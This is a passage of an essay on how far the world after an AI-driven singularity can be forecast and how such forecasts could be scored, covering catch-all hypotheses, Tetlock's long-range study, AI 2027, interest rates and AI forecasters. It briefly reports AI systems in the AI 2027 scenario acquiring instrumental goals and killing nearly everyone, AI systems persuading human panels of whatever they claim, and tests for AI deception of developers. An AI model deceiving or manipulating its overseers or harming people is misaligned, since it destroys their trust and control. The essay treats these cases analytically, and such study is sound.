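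This is a single test on a single series. Wide forecasts are also more likely to contain the actual value, although width alone wouldn't explain the smaller errors. Maheu and Song (2013) also share information across regimes in *A New Structural Break Model with Application to Canadian Inflation Forecasting*.

The common distribution is wide if past regimes differed a lot. It is also wide if there were only a few of them, because the forecaster then can't tell how much regimes usually differ. If a parameter is normally distributed across n regimes, the standard 95 per cent interval for its next value extends

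$$t_{n-1}\sqrt{1+\frac{1}{n}}$$

sample standard deviations on each side of the average, where t is a cut-off from Student's t distribution. This is 2.6 for seven regimes, 5.0 for three and 15.6 for two. With one regime, there is no way to calculate an interval at all.

The interest-rate data contained seven regimes, while Hanson's history of growth contains three. The interval for the next speed-up was very wide because there are only two speed-ups between those three regimes.

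A forecaster with little data also has to rely more on her initial assumptions. Even with seven regimes, Pesaran and colleagues had to choose carefully how much variation between regimes to assume in advance. If they assumed too little, the model pulled the estimates for all the regimes towards the same average. With two or three regimes, this assumption could largely determine the answer.

Uncertainty about a growth rate makes long-range forecasts especially unreliable. Suppose independent shocks move output by about 3 per cent a year. Over ten years they partly cancel, giving a spread of 0.03 × √10, or about 0.1. If the forecaster is instead unsure of the growth rate itself, with a spread of 20 percentage points, the same error repeats every year and the spread after ten years is 10 × 0.2 = 2. These are the spreads in the first example, so a spread of 2 could arise even if growth after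 the transition were perfectly steady, at a rate that nobody today can predict.

The method also assumes that the next regime will come from the same distribution as the earlier ones. This is plausible for one country's interest rates. A supporter of the event horizon thesis would deny it for a world run by superintelligent agents, and data from earlier regimes can't settle the matter.

### Possibilities missing from the list

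A forecaster who draws a new growth rate knows that growth rates exist, but she may be unaware of other possibilities that matter more. The philosophers Steele and Stefánsson (*Beyond Uncertainty*, 2021) count someone as aware of a possibility only if she could take it into account in her decision without more evidence or reflection. For example, when Iceland built its first hydropower plant in 1904, the people who chose it over imported coal didn't take its effect on the climate into account, although this now looks like one of the best reasons for their decision.

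Let c be the credence that a forecaster gives to the catch-all hypothesis, "something not on my list". Suppose an event has a probability q if one of her listed hypotheses is true and r if the catch-all is true. By the ordinary rules of probability, its overall probability is (1 − c)q + cr. If she has no idea what r is, she can say only that

$$(1-c)\,q\;\le\;P(\text{event})\;\le\;(1-c)\,q+c.$$

Suppose the event is that most people will be richer ten years after the transition than just before it, and that q is 0.6. If c is 0.02, the probability lies between 0.588 and 0.608. If c is 0.3, it lies between 0.42 and 0.72, and she can't say whether the event is more likely than not. The width of the range always equals c, so she can't narrow it by studying her listed hypotheses more carefully. (The range is a kind of imprecise credence.)

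She sometimes knows r even though she can't say what the catch-all contains. If relativity is correct, nobody will send a signal faster than light in any of the futures she hasn't imagined. In such cases the catch-all adds no uncertainty, which helps explain why physical limits are the easiest things to predict about the later world.

The catch-all can add much more uncertainty to a forecast of an amount. If c is only 0.02 but the average value of X under the catch-all differs by 10 from its average under the listed hypotheses, this adds c(1 − c) × 10², or 1.96, to the variance, which would nearly double the total in the first example. A difference of 10 in X means output about 22,000 times larger or smaller, and a forecaster who doesn't know what the catch-all contains can't rule this out.

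Some philosophers doubt that the catch-all makes sense. Steele and Stefánsson ask how anyone could have in mind every possibility she has failed to consider, when she can't describe them and may lack the concepts to do so. They prefer a more modest version that covers the possibilities a person suspects she has left out and might later be able to describe. De Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, argues that the case against catch-alls fails, and that standard Bayesian methods can treat becoming aware of something new as drawing finer distinctions.

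The modest version is easier to understand, but it makes c less complete. It leaves out anything people will never be able to describe, and it gives no warning to someone who doesn't suspect that her list has gaps.

### Whether anyone can estimate the catch-all

We can estimate a person's value of c by offering her bets. In *Awareness of Unawareness*, the economists Karni and Vierø (2014) describe two medicines, each of which may succeed, fail or do something that isn't on the list. Four of the nine possible combinations involve only listed results. People can settle a bet on an unlisted side effect because they will be able to see it if it appears. If a ticket pays 100 dollars when a new medicine has an unlisted effect, someone who values the ticket at 5 dollars presumably gives that effect a credence of about 5 per cent.

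The theory also assigns a value to the unknown result itself, since some people find the prospect of a surprise exciting and others frightening. A single decision may therefore not reveal whether a person thinks surprises are likely or merely thinks they would be terrible.

Steele and Stefánsson discuss a policymaker who is considering whether to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. She would favour the plan under every outcome she can list, but rejects it because of what she may have missed. Suppose the listed outcomes are worth 10 units to her, an unlisted one would lose her L units, and she gives an unlisted one probability c. Her refusal implies that cL is greater than 10(1 − c). L must then be above 490 if c is 0.02, but only above about 23 if c is 0.3.

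Bets can show what someone believes, but her belief may be badly wrong. To check it, she has to look at how often past forecasters missed something important. Steele and Stefánsson think this record can give her at least a rough value, and they treat radical technological change as a prime example of when people should expect to have missed something. When scientists in the late 1960s first sent information between computers the size of small houses, most people could not foresee that their work would lead to pocket computers with access to nearly all human knowledge.

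Very few past cases resemble the transition. Suppose we count the arrival of farming and of industry as two cases, and assume that nobody had listed the most important consequences of either. If every value of c was equally likely initially, these two surprises give an average estimate of 75 per cent and a 95 per cent interval from 29 to 99 per cent. They make a value of 0.02 look much too low, but they hardly help to choose between 0.4 and 0.9.

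Statisticians can better estimate the chance of seeing something new when they have many observations of the same process. If a naturalist catches 100 butterflies, and eight belong to species that appear only once in her catch, there is roughly an 8 per cent chance that the next butterfly will belong to a species she hasn't caught. I. J. Good, who also described the intelligence explosion, helped develop this method. It doesn't work for the transition because nobody can observe many such transitions.

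The value of c also depends on how the forecaster writes her list. If her hypotheses are that world output will rise, fall or stay the same, they cover every possibility and c is zero. If she lists particular forms of government, c may be large. She can therefore reduce c by asking broader questions, but she will learn less from the answers.

Learning more does not always lower c. Karni and Vierø point out that explorers had less of the Earth left to discover after each voyage, whereas scientists learned from the discovery of atoms and of the structure of DNA that they had been more ignorant than they thought. If AI leads to discoveries of the second kind, forecasters may come to think they are missing more possibilities as the transition approaches.

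I think nobody can estimate c well for the world after the transition. A forecaster can at most give a rough range for each question, with high values for detailed questions about society and much lower values for broad physical questions.

### What later forecasters will know

People alive in 2045 will know whether the transition has happened, and today's forecaster knows that they will. The reflection principle, which the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed in 1984, connects her present credences with later ones. It requires that

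$$P(A\mid\text{my later credence in }A\text{ will be }r)=r.$$

Her present credence should therefore equal the average of the credences she might have later, weighted by how likely she is to have each. Suppose she thinks there is a 25 per cent chance that new evidence will lead her to put the probability of a transition by 2045 at 90 per cent, and a 75 per cent chance that it will lead her to put it at 10 per cent. Her credence today should be 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1, or 30 per cent.

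The principle also applies to better-informed people. In the example of the fifty forms of government, today's forecaster gives each form a 2 per cent chance of being the one later people are certain of, so the average of the credences they might have in it is also 2 per cent. She can be sure they will know the answer, but this doesn't help her guess it.

The law of total variance gives a similar result for amounts. Today's variance equals the average variance after learning something plus the variance of the new mean. In the first example, finding out whether the transition has happened reduces the variance from 2.05 to an average of 1.21. A forecaster should therefore expect to become less uncertain on average, although she will become more uncertain in the 30 per cent of cases where the transition has happened.

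The usual argument for the reflection principle is that a bookmaker can guarantee that someone who violates it loses money. Suppose Anna's credence in a claim is 50 per cent today, but she is sure that it will be 40 per cent next month. A bookmaker can sell her a ticket for 50 cents that pays 1 dollar if the claim is true, then buy it back next month for 40 cents. She loses 10 cents whether the claim is true or false. Steele and Stefánsson give a longer version, with four bets, for someone who is unsure what her later credence will be.

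The principle has several exceptions, including forgetting. Anna knows what she ate for breakfast today, and she shouldn't become less sure of it just because she won't remember next year. She also shouldn't defer to her later self if she expects to be on a mind-altering drug by then.

A harder case is an experience that changes a person's whole way of forming beliefs without making it clearly better or worse. Steele and Stefánsson set such cases aside, but becoming superhuman might be one. If Vinge's comparison with an embryo and a child is right, today's forecaster might not count the superhuman as a later version of herself. Steele and Stefánsson mention the philosopher Brian Hedden's view that reflection principles are just instances of a general rule about deferring to experts. On this view, it doesn't matter whether the later forecaster is the same person, or even a human, as long as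 she has all the evidence today's forecaster has and reasons at least as well.

Extinction creates a different problem. Suppose today's forecaster gives humanity a 90 per cent chance of surviving the transition. Any human alive afterwards will be certain that humanity survived. Today's forecaster would be wrong to raise her own credence to 100 per cent on those grounds, because the possible later credences have to cover every possible future, including those where no later forecaster exists.

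Steele and Stefánsson extend the principle to unawareness. In one of their examples, a person deciding whether to go to the beach gives sun and cloud 40 per cent each and keeps 20 per cent for some other kind of weather she can't think of, which is in fact mist. She expects that when she does think of it, her credences in sun and cloud will become either 60 and 20 per cent or 20 and 60 per cent, and she considers these equally likely. Her expected future credences average 40 per cent each, the same as her current ones, so she satisfies the principle even though she is certain that she will come to consider one of the two three times as likely as the other.

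Some theorists have proposed a stricter rule, called reverse Bayesianism, under which thinking of a new possibility should not change the ratios between old credences. Steele and Stefánsson reject it as a general rule. If they are right, a forecaster who discovers a new possibility may have to revise q as well as c.

Their principle also lets her check c for consistency. If she expects to find that something unlisted decided three in ten of her forecasts, she shouldn't give the catch-all only 2 per cent now. They apply similar reasoning to preferences. Someone who predicts that she would reject a plan if she were more aware but otherwise the same has a reason to reject it today.

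The principle's main limitation is that it requires a forecaster to have definite credences about what she will later believe. Steele and Stefánsson admit it is far from obvious that she will have them, but point out that she may be able to predict how a discovery would affect her present beliefs without knowing what the discovery will be. If she has no idea how superintelligence would change her views, she can't use the principle to decide what to believe now.

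### Forecasting when change speeds up

Even people who know what the later world is like may be unable to forecast far ahead. Suppose forecasts of some quantity are useful for up to five years. If everything that affects it starts to happen ten times as fast, five years' worth of change will take six months, so forecasts will be useful for only six months. In general, if change runs k times as fast, the range of useful forecasts is divided by k. This is a simplification, but the result doesn't depend on exactly how errors grow with time.

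With independent shocks of 3 per cent a year, for example, the spread reaches about 0.067 after five years. At ten times the speed it reaches the same level after six months. (A speed-up of ten matches the century of technological progress in a decade that MacAskill and Moorhouse expect.)

The problem is worse if some things don't speed up. In a country that holds elections every four years, a government's whole term now falls within the five-year range. If the range shrank to six months, voters would be choosing a government for a term eight times as long as anyone could forecast. Forecasts of the tides, by contrast, would change little if research became ten times faster.

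A forecaster who also thinks ten times as fast would experience those six months as five years, so she would have as much time to think and respond as people have now. Humans thinking at normal speed could read her forecasts but would still have only six months. This partly supports Lorrey's claim that the horizon recedes for people who become more intelligent as they approach it.

For someone forecasting today, ten years after the start of such a transition is as distant as a century at the old pace. The pace could also fall. If AI made political institutions so stable that politics changed at a hundredth of its present speed, a five-year range would become 500 years. People living then would find politics far easier to forecast than anyone does today, even if technology were still changing quickly.

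### The four positions as settings of the model

Under the event horizon thesis, c is close to 1 for almost every question about the world after the transition. The probability of an event then lies between about 0 and about 1, and σ₁ has no defensible value because earlier regimes are no guide to the next. A supporter of the thesis can still estimate p, since p concerns when the transition will happen. Vinge's milder claim requires only that c and σ₁ be larger than for earlier changes.

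Those who think that known theories will still apply set c and σ₁ separately for each question. For the signal delay between distant colonies, both are close to zero. Hanson's prediction that nearly all em wages will be within a factor of four of hardware costs allows an error of about ±1.4 in the natural logarithm, which is wide but still useful. For fashions a decade after the transition, someone who thinks known theories will still apply could reasonably agree with Vinge that both are very large.

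Vingean uncertainty requires σ₁ to be small for what an agent achieves once its goal is known, but allows it to be large for the agent's actions. Here the regimes are the goals the agent might have. Suppose there are five equally likely goals, with average outcomes of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 on some scale, each with a spread of 0.3. The total variance is 2.09, and about 96 per cent of it comes from not knowing the goal. Learning the goal would reduce the spread from 1.45 to 0.3. If the list of goals may be incomplete, c must also be large, and much of this advantage disappears.

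People who treat the problem as one of deep uncertainty use ranges instead of single values. They might let c run from 0.02 to 0.3 and q from 0.5 to 0.7, which puts the probability that most people will be richer between 0.35 and 0.79. They need to narrow this range only if different probabilities within it would lead them to different decisions. Once change is ten times as fast, as much would change during a year spent looking for better evidence as in ten years at the old pace.

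## Whether forecasts on either side of the transition can be checked

A forecaster's probabilities are untested until someone compares them with what happens. People can often do this within a few years for forecasts about the period before the transition, but for forecasts about the period after it, there may be no clear question, no reliable record, or no one to make the comparison.

### Scoring a forecast

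A common way to grade a probability is the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast f and the outcome x, where x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

$$\text{score}=(f-x)^2.$$

A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 1. Someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25.

In a passage Vinge quoted, I. J. Good wrote that it was "more probable than not" that an ultraintelligent machine would be built in the twentieth century. No one built one. If Good meant 60 per cent, his Brier score is (0.6 − 0)², or 0.36. A sceptic who said 10 per cent scores 0.01, and lower is better. But one event can't show that the sceptic was the better forecaster, since the sceptic might have said 10 per cent about everything.

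The rule rewards honesty. If Good believed 60 per cent and said so, his expected score would be 0.24 (0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36). If he believed 60 per cent but said 100 per cent, it would be 0.40, which is worse.

A low score is impressive only if the questions were hard. Someone who says there is no chance that Iceland will test a nuclear weapon this year will score 0 without knowing anything about nuclear weapons. Researchers therefore compare forecasters with each other on the same questions, or with a simple rule such as "nothing will change".

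### Forecasts over 25 years

The best evidence on long-range forecasts comes from a small project that the psychologist Philip Tetlock began in the 1980s. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored predictions that 13 people made in 1988 and 34 people made in 1997. The forecasters estimated the chance that each of about twenty countries or groups would declare itself a nuclear power, backed by a test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also forecast whether borders would change or regions would secede. They spent about a minute on each country.

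Tetlock and his co-authors counted people as experts if the topic was a large part of their professional work. They compared the forecasters with two simple rules. One always predicts no change. The other always gives the frequency with which changes actually occurred, which nobody could have known in advance. The average Brier scores were:

| Questions | Years ahead | Experts | Non-experts | "No change" | True frequency |
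|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons | 10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Nuclear weapons | 25 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Borders | 5 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Borders | 10 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Borders | 25 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.17 |

Accuracy fell as forecasts extended further ahead, but even the 25-year forecasts beat both rules. Over 25 years, nuclear experts gave an average probability of 72 per cent to the changes that occurred and 9 per cent to those that didn't. Expertise didn't improve forecasts of border changes, where errors also grew about two and a half times as fast as in the nuclear forecasts.

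This refutes the claim that nobody can forecast world politics 25 years ahead. But Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose things that change slowly, and they admit to posing easy questions in a calm period of history. Only a few countries became nuclear powers, so the result depends heavily on Pakistan, India and North Korea. A similar study that spanned the transition would need questions about things that keep changing slowly while AI research speeds up, and borders might not be one of them.

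The same forecasters also estimated the risk of nuclear war, and their answers show how a good record can mislead. In 1997 the nuclear experts put the chance of a nuclear weapon being used in combat within ten years at 5 per cent on average, and the others put it at 13 per cent. No such attack happened, so the experts scored better. If one had happened by 2007, the experts would have scored worse over the 10- and 25-year questions, at 0.85 against 0.73 for the others. Forecasters who score best by expecting continuity will do worst if the transition ends it.

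A good record also didn't help much with the distant future. Experts and non-experts gave almost the same average chance of nuclear use within 50 years (29 and 30 per cent) and within 100 years (40 and 42 per cent), so relying only on the experts would have barely changed the forecast.

### Why long-range tests are rare

Luke Muehlhauser looked for other studies of forecasts made at least ten years ahead, and reported in Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* that it was hard to learn much from them. Many of the forecasts were too vague to grade. In 1964, forecasters expected "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. A computer that beats the world chess champion might count, or it might not. A 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 is much easier to check. (It was somewhat too high.)

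Precise forecasts can also be hard to check if the records change. A 1967 forecast put the number of people aged 14 and over in the United States in 2000 at about 232 million. Researchers who tried to grade it found two sources that disagreed substantially, and one of them counted only people aged 15 and over. This problem arose after 33 years of ordinary change, and keeping consistent records through a singularity will be much harder.

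Most of the old forecasts also lacked probabilities, and hardly any had a simple rule to compare them with. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody connected with even the best-known forecasting exercises had gone back to check them, and forecasters who know that nobody will check have little reason to be careful.

### Forecasts of AI progress

Forecasts of AI progress are easier to test because the events they concern arrive quickly. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. According to the Forecasting Research Institute (2025), AI experts in its 2022 tournament had given this a probability of 8.6 per cent, and superforecasters, people with the best records in forecasting contests, had given it 2.3 per cent. Their Brier scores, for which lower is better, were 0.84 and 0.95. A forecast of 50 per cent would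 have scored 0.25.

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys AI experts regularly. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, a 2026 report on one of these surveys, the institute concluded that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

Early results are evidence that experts' forecasts have been too slow, but they exaggerate the error. Suppose an expert gives each of ten events a 50 per cent chance of happening by 2030, and three of them have happened by the end of 2026. None of the other seven can count as a failure until 2030. Anyone who grades only the settled questions will find three events that happened and none that failed to, and will think the expert's probabilities were too low. But two more events may happen by the deadline, which would bring the total to the five out of ten that her forecasts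 implied.

Experts could also underestimate how quickly AI will improve on benchmarks and still be right about superintelligence. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that most of its panel's forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. An AI's good score on a mathematics test doesn't show which group is right.

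Sometimes a forecast cannot be checked because the outcome cannot be measured precisely enough. METR estimates an AI model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Its 2026 estimate for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview ranged from 8.5 to 55 hours. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because its set of tasks was not built for models this capable. If one forecaster had predicted 12 hours and another 50, this estimate could not show who was closer.

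### Grading a scenario

In 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed story about the arrival of superintelligence. In the story, AI systems take over coding in early 2027 and reach superintelligence about a year later. In the ending the group thought more likely, the AI systems kill nearly everyone in 2030.

Whether every detail came true is a poor test of a story like AI 2027. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote it, said in a 2026 podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, that the group tried to choose the most likely answer to the big questions and then had to fill in details that were each unlikely. For example, the AI systems in the story come to value for their own sake things that are useful for almost any goal, which Lifland remembered the group giving perhaps a 10 or 20 per cent chance. If a story has five independent details with a 20 per cent chance each, the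 chance that all five are right is about 0.03 per cent.

Choosing the most likely event at every step would not solve the problem. Lifland imagined a 3 per cent chance each month that something extremely strange happens. A writer who always chose the most likely course would include no such events in two years, even though the chance of at least one in 24 months is 1 − 0.97^24, or about 52 per cent. Lifland thought *AI 2027* probably contained too few strange events, though adding more would have given critics more to attack.

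The fairest method is to give each claim in the story its own probability and score it separately. Some claims would still be hard to grade. For example, in the story, AI systems make software progress 1.5 times as fast by early 2026 as it would be with humans alone. Checking this would require knowing how fast humans would have worked without AI, and no company runs a full-scale comparison without AI to measure that.

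The date is also easy to misread. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, had a median close to the story's timeline when the writing began, but it had moved later by publication. Lifland said everyone on the team considered 2027 one of the most likely years. When many years are possible, even the most likely one might have only a 15 per cent chance. If nothing happens that year, a forecaster who gave it 15 per cent scores 0.02, which is very good.

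The story becomes much less certain once AI speeds up AI research. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander, who rewrote drafts of the story, calls the speed of this feedback one of the biggest gaps in his own forecast. AI companies would then have far more research talent than computing power, and nobody has seen how progress responds to that combination. Progress might nearly stop for lack of computers, or it might become extremely fast. Alexander thinks the AI Futures Project has done some of the best work on the question, and that even its members have low confidence in their answers.

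### How much of the disagreement about dates is about definitions

Alexander's forecasts separate disagreement about definitions from disagreement about AI, because he gives dates for several milestones himself. He defines AGI as AI that could do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs, and puts the chance at 25 per cent by 2027, 50 per cent by 2034 and 75 per cent by 2045. He then estimates how long after AGI each of the other milestones will come:

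| Milestone | Median gap after AGI | Rough date |
|---|---|---|
| AI could do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs | none | 2034 |
| AI is smarter than the top human geniuses in 90 per cent of fields | 4 years | 2038 |
| AI actually does half of knowledge-work jobs | 10 years | 2044 |
| AI could produce a century of technological progress in a year | 10 years | 2044 |

The dates are rough because adding two medians doesn't always give the median of the total. Changing the definition moves his date by up to ten years. But even for a single definition, the middle half of his forecast covers 18 years, so clearer definitions would remove only part of the uncertainty.

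Other surveys use stricter definitions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from June 2026, asked about AI that outperforms nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Experts gave a median chance of 80 per cent that this will happen before 2100. If it does, the median expert expects it by 2050 and the median superforecaster by 2047. The experts' answers therefore imply a chance of about 40 per cent by 2050. Part of the 16-year gap between Alexander's median and the experts' must come from the stricter definition, but nobody can tell how much, because different people answered different questions.

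People would still disagree even if they shared a definition. In the panel Murphy and colleagues studied, about half of the variation in forecasts came from differences between experts and about half from each expert's own uncertainty.

### Questions that stop making sense

A forecast about the years after the transition may be impossible to check because its question no longer has an answer. Alexander gave a 50 per cent chance that AI would be doing half of knowledge work less than ten years after it became able to do most of it. He declined to give a date for 75 per cent, because other changes would by then have made the idea of AI spreading through the economy obsolete.

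Forecasters can partly avoid this by letting people decide later. The institute's AGI question depends on whether most of its panel will agree that AGI exists, so the panel doesn't have to settle every detail of the definition in advance. This works well unless the panel no longer exists or AI systems have become so persuasive that its members believe whatever the systems claim.

Forecasts of human extinction can be scored only if humanity survives, and this distorts forecasters' records even before the transition. Suppose Anna puts the chance of extinction at 1 per cent and Ben puts it at 30 per cent. If humanity survives, Anna's Brier score is 0.0001 and Ben's is 0.09, where lower is better. Anna therefore does better whenever the two are scored, however large the risk was. The Brier score normally gives forecasters a reason to report what they believe, but here someone who cares only about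 her record should say 0 per cent whatever she believes.

Even if everyone survives, people will probably see only one transition. A forecaster could learn from her mistakes about the decades that follow, but if she predicted the transition badly, she could not try again.

### Bets and interest rates

The winner of a bet on the singularity may be dead or too rich to care about the money. One way around this is to pay the pessimist first. Suppose Ben, who expects disaster by 2040, takes 100 dollars from Anna in 2026 and promises to pay her 200 in 2040 if they are both alive. If he is right, he gets to use the money and never repays it.

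But Ben could do better at a bank. If he can borrow at 3 per cent above inflation, he will owe only about 151 dollars in 2040. An ordinary loan is therefore a kind of bet on the transition. If many people expected either disaster or enormous wealth, they would want to spend more now and lend less, and interest rates would rise.

The size of the effect is easy to estimate. Suppose lenders would accept an annual rate of r₀ for a loan of T years if they expected no transition. If they think there is a probability q that the repayment will be worthless to them, they will want a higher rate r to make up for it:

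$$(1-q)\,e^{rT}=e^{r_0T}\quad\Rightarrow\quad r=r_0+\frac{1}{T}\ln\frac{1}{1-q}.$$

For a 30-year loan, a 10 per cent chance that a transition will make the lender's money worthless adds about 0.35 percentage points to the interest rate, and a 50 per cent chance adds about 2.3. Low long-term rates would therefore be fairly strong evidence that lenders don't think this outcome is likely. They would do little to rule out a belief that the chance is 10 per cent, because ordinary changes in government borrowing could easily hide an effect that small.

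Under the formula, expecting extinction and expecting extreme abundance both raise interest rates, so high rates can't show which one lenders expect. Rates may also rise because AI companies borrow heavily to build data centres, even if those companies expect only ordinary profits. Some people who expect a transition will save more instead of less. A worker who thinks AI will destroy her wages has a strong reason to buy shares now, and if enough workers do the same, rates could fall.

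Markets may also be wrong. Their forecasts are valuable because people who spot mistakes can profit by correcting them, but a trader who has to wait 30 years for that profit has much less reason to make the correction.

### Scoring early signs

Since nobody can wait for the final outcome, forecasters could score predictions of earlier events that should lead to it. Tetlock and colleagues suggest breaking a forecast into if-then steps, and their example shows both why this helps and how it can go wrong.

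In a hypothetical example, two forecasters in 1997 both give an 18 per cent chance that North Korea will have nuclear weapons by 2007. The first gives the regime a 20 per cent chance of surviving, and a 90 per cent chance of getting the weapons if it does. The second gives it a 90 per cent chance of surviving, and a 20 per cent chance of getting the weapons in that case. Both pairs of probabilities multiply to 18 per cent, so the combined forecast doesn't show their disagreement.

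The regime did survive, and it tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. Their scores are:

| Forecaster | Score on survival | Score on weapons if the regime survives |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.64 | 0.01 |
| Second | 0.01 | 0.64 |

Anyone who had judged the forecasters on the early sign would have trusted the second one and been badly wrong about the weapons, because someone can be good at predicting whether a dictatorship will collapse without knowing anything about its reactors.

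Sarma and colleagues recommend watching the share of AI research that AI systems do. Forecasters could earn excellent scores for predicting that share, but those scores would be better evidence of who understands AI companies than of who understands what a superintelligence would do or how governments would react to it.

Early signs are most useful when two theories clearly predict different ones. If one theory implies that AI systems will rarely try to deceive their developers before becoming superintelligent, and another implies that they will often try, careful tests now can favour one of them. That result would make the other theory somewhat less credible, though the favoured theory may still fail later.

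### AI forecasters

AI systems might eventually make better forecasts than people. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Human Superforecasters*, tested leading models on 464 questions and found that they seemed to beat the human crowd but were well behind superforecasters. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that in October 2025 GPT-4.5 had an average Brier score, where lower is better, of 0.101 on ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's test of AI forecasters, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters.

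By July 2026, AI systems had almost caught up with superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, was the first to rank above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites.

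The comparison between superforecasters and AI systems is weaker than it sounds, because the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has to estimate statistically how they would do on today's questions. In *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, Hatch objects that people and AI systems have therefore answered completely different questions. He has a commercial interest in the answer because he works for Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions. But the institute also mentions the age of its data, and it plans a new round for autumn 2026.

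These tests mostly concern the near future. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander asked two AI forecasters how likely it was that Americans would have half as many colds by 2040. They answered 7 and 8.8 per cent, and a human superforecaster said 5 to 10 per cent. This agreement is encouraging, but forecasters who have read much the same evidence can share a mistake, and nobody will know until 2040. Alexander notes that there is less data on how AI forecasters handle long-term or very strange events. When they gave a US-China treaty to slow down AI a 1 to 2 per cent chance, he didn't give up hope, because he thought the question was outside what they are good at.

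It is also unclear how much better any forecaster could get. In an article that Alexander quotes, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting events such as elections, because they think humans are already close to the limit that chance imposes. Evidence for such a limit depends on what researchers compare forecasts with. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top* discusses a study in which prediction markets were only 6 per cent better than a simple model at forecasting films' takings. But the model used the number of screens showing each film and how often people searched for it, which already captured much of what anyone could predict.

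In some systems, better information lets forecasters see only slightly further ahead. Suppose forecast errors double every two days, as they might in a weather model. A forecaster whose starting measurements are ten times more accurate gains about 6.6 days (2 × log₂ 10). If everything in that system happened ten times as fast, she would gain only about 16 hours. She would gain much more in a slower system, and an AI forecaster might also notice patterns that humans have missed, so the limit will differ from one question to another.

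Trusted AI forecasters would create a further difficulty, because people would act on their predictions. A reader of Astral Codex Ten pointed out that forecasts of how common colds will be could affect whether people pay for cleaner air, and therefore how common colds become. An accurate forecast has to allow for its own effect. Suppose that announcing a probability p of a cyberattack leads companies to take precautions that reduce the real probability to 0.6 − 0.5p. The forecaster should announce 40 per cent, because the real probability would then be 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4, which matches the forecast.

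Sometimes no accurate forecast exists, because announcing a forecast changes the risk. Suppose companies take precautions only if the forecast risk is above 50 per cent, and the actual risk is 10 per cent with precautions and 70 per cent without. Announcing 70 per cent lowers the risk to 10 per cent, while announcing 10 per cent leaves it at 70. The forecast of 70 per cent will usually get a bad score, but it is far more useful because it prompts companies to take precautions. Judging AI forecasters by their scores alone could therefore penalise the warnings that people most need.

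### Vinge's dates

Vinge's predictions are old enough to check in part. He said he would be surprised if a singularity came before 2005 or after 2030. He gave these dates because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like his for thirty years. If people keep repeating a prediction that something will happen in thirty years, the deadline keeps moving and the prediction can't be checked.

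In 1993, Vernor Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if the singularity came before 2005 or after 2030. It did not come before 2005, but people who expected it to take centuries were also right about that. The later date is the main test of his forecast, and it is still about four years away. Vinge gave no probability, so a reader has to guess what "surprised" meant. If he would have given 10 per cent to each side of his window, his Brier score, where 0 is perfect, would be 0.04 for a singularity in 2029 and 0.64 for one in 2035.

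Vinge also offered an early sign that he might be wrong. He expected that if brain cells do much more computing than most researchers believed, improvements in computer hardware would begin levelling off in the early 2000s, because people would be unable to automate the design work. Processor clock speeds stopped rising quickly in about 2005, but chipmakers kept improving performance in other ways, such as putting several processors on one chip. Vinge hadn't said which measure of performance he meant, so both sides could cite this as evidence.

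The ranking he gave in 1998 is even harder to check because it has no probabilities or dates. He put an abrupt takeoff first. In the posts of Finney and colleagues, this takeoff would happen among widely distributed computer systems. He put the failure to manage complex software second. The amplification of human intelligence tied for third with "Metaman", a gentle transition in which people and their technology gradually come to form one larger being. He called betting on these outcomes at that time "really foolish".

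Vinge had named AI as a possible mechanism in 1993, but the four ranked routes did not separately list AI trained by a few companies in large data centres, which now looks like the most plausible route. A transition by this route would count against the ranking, but not by any definite amount. Vinge's second possibility, that people never learn to manage the complexity, could be disproved but never confirmed, because someone might always succeed the following year.
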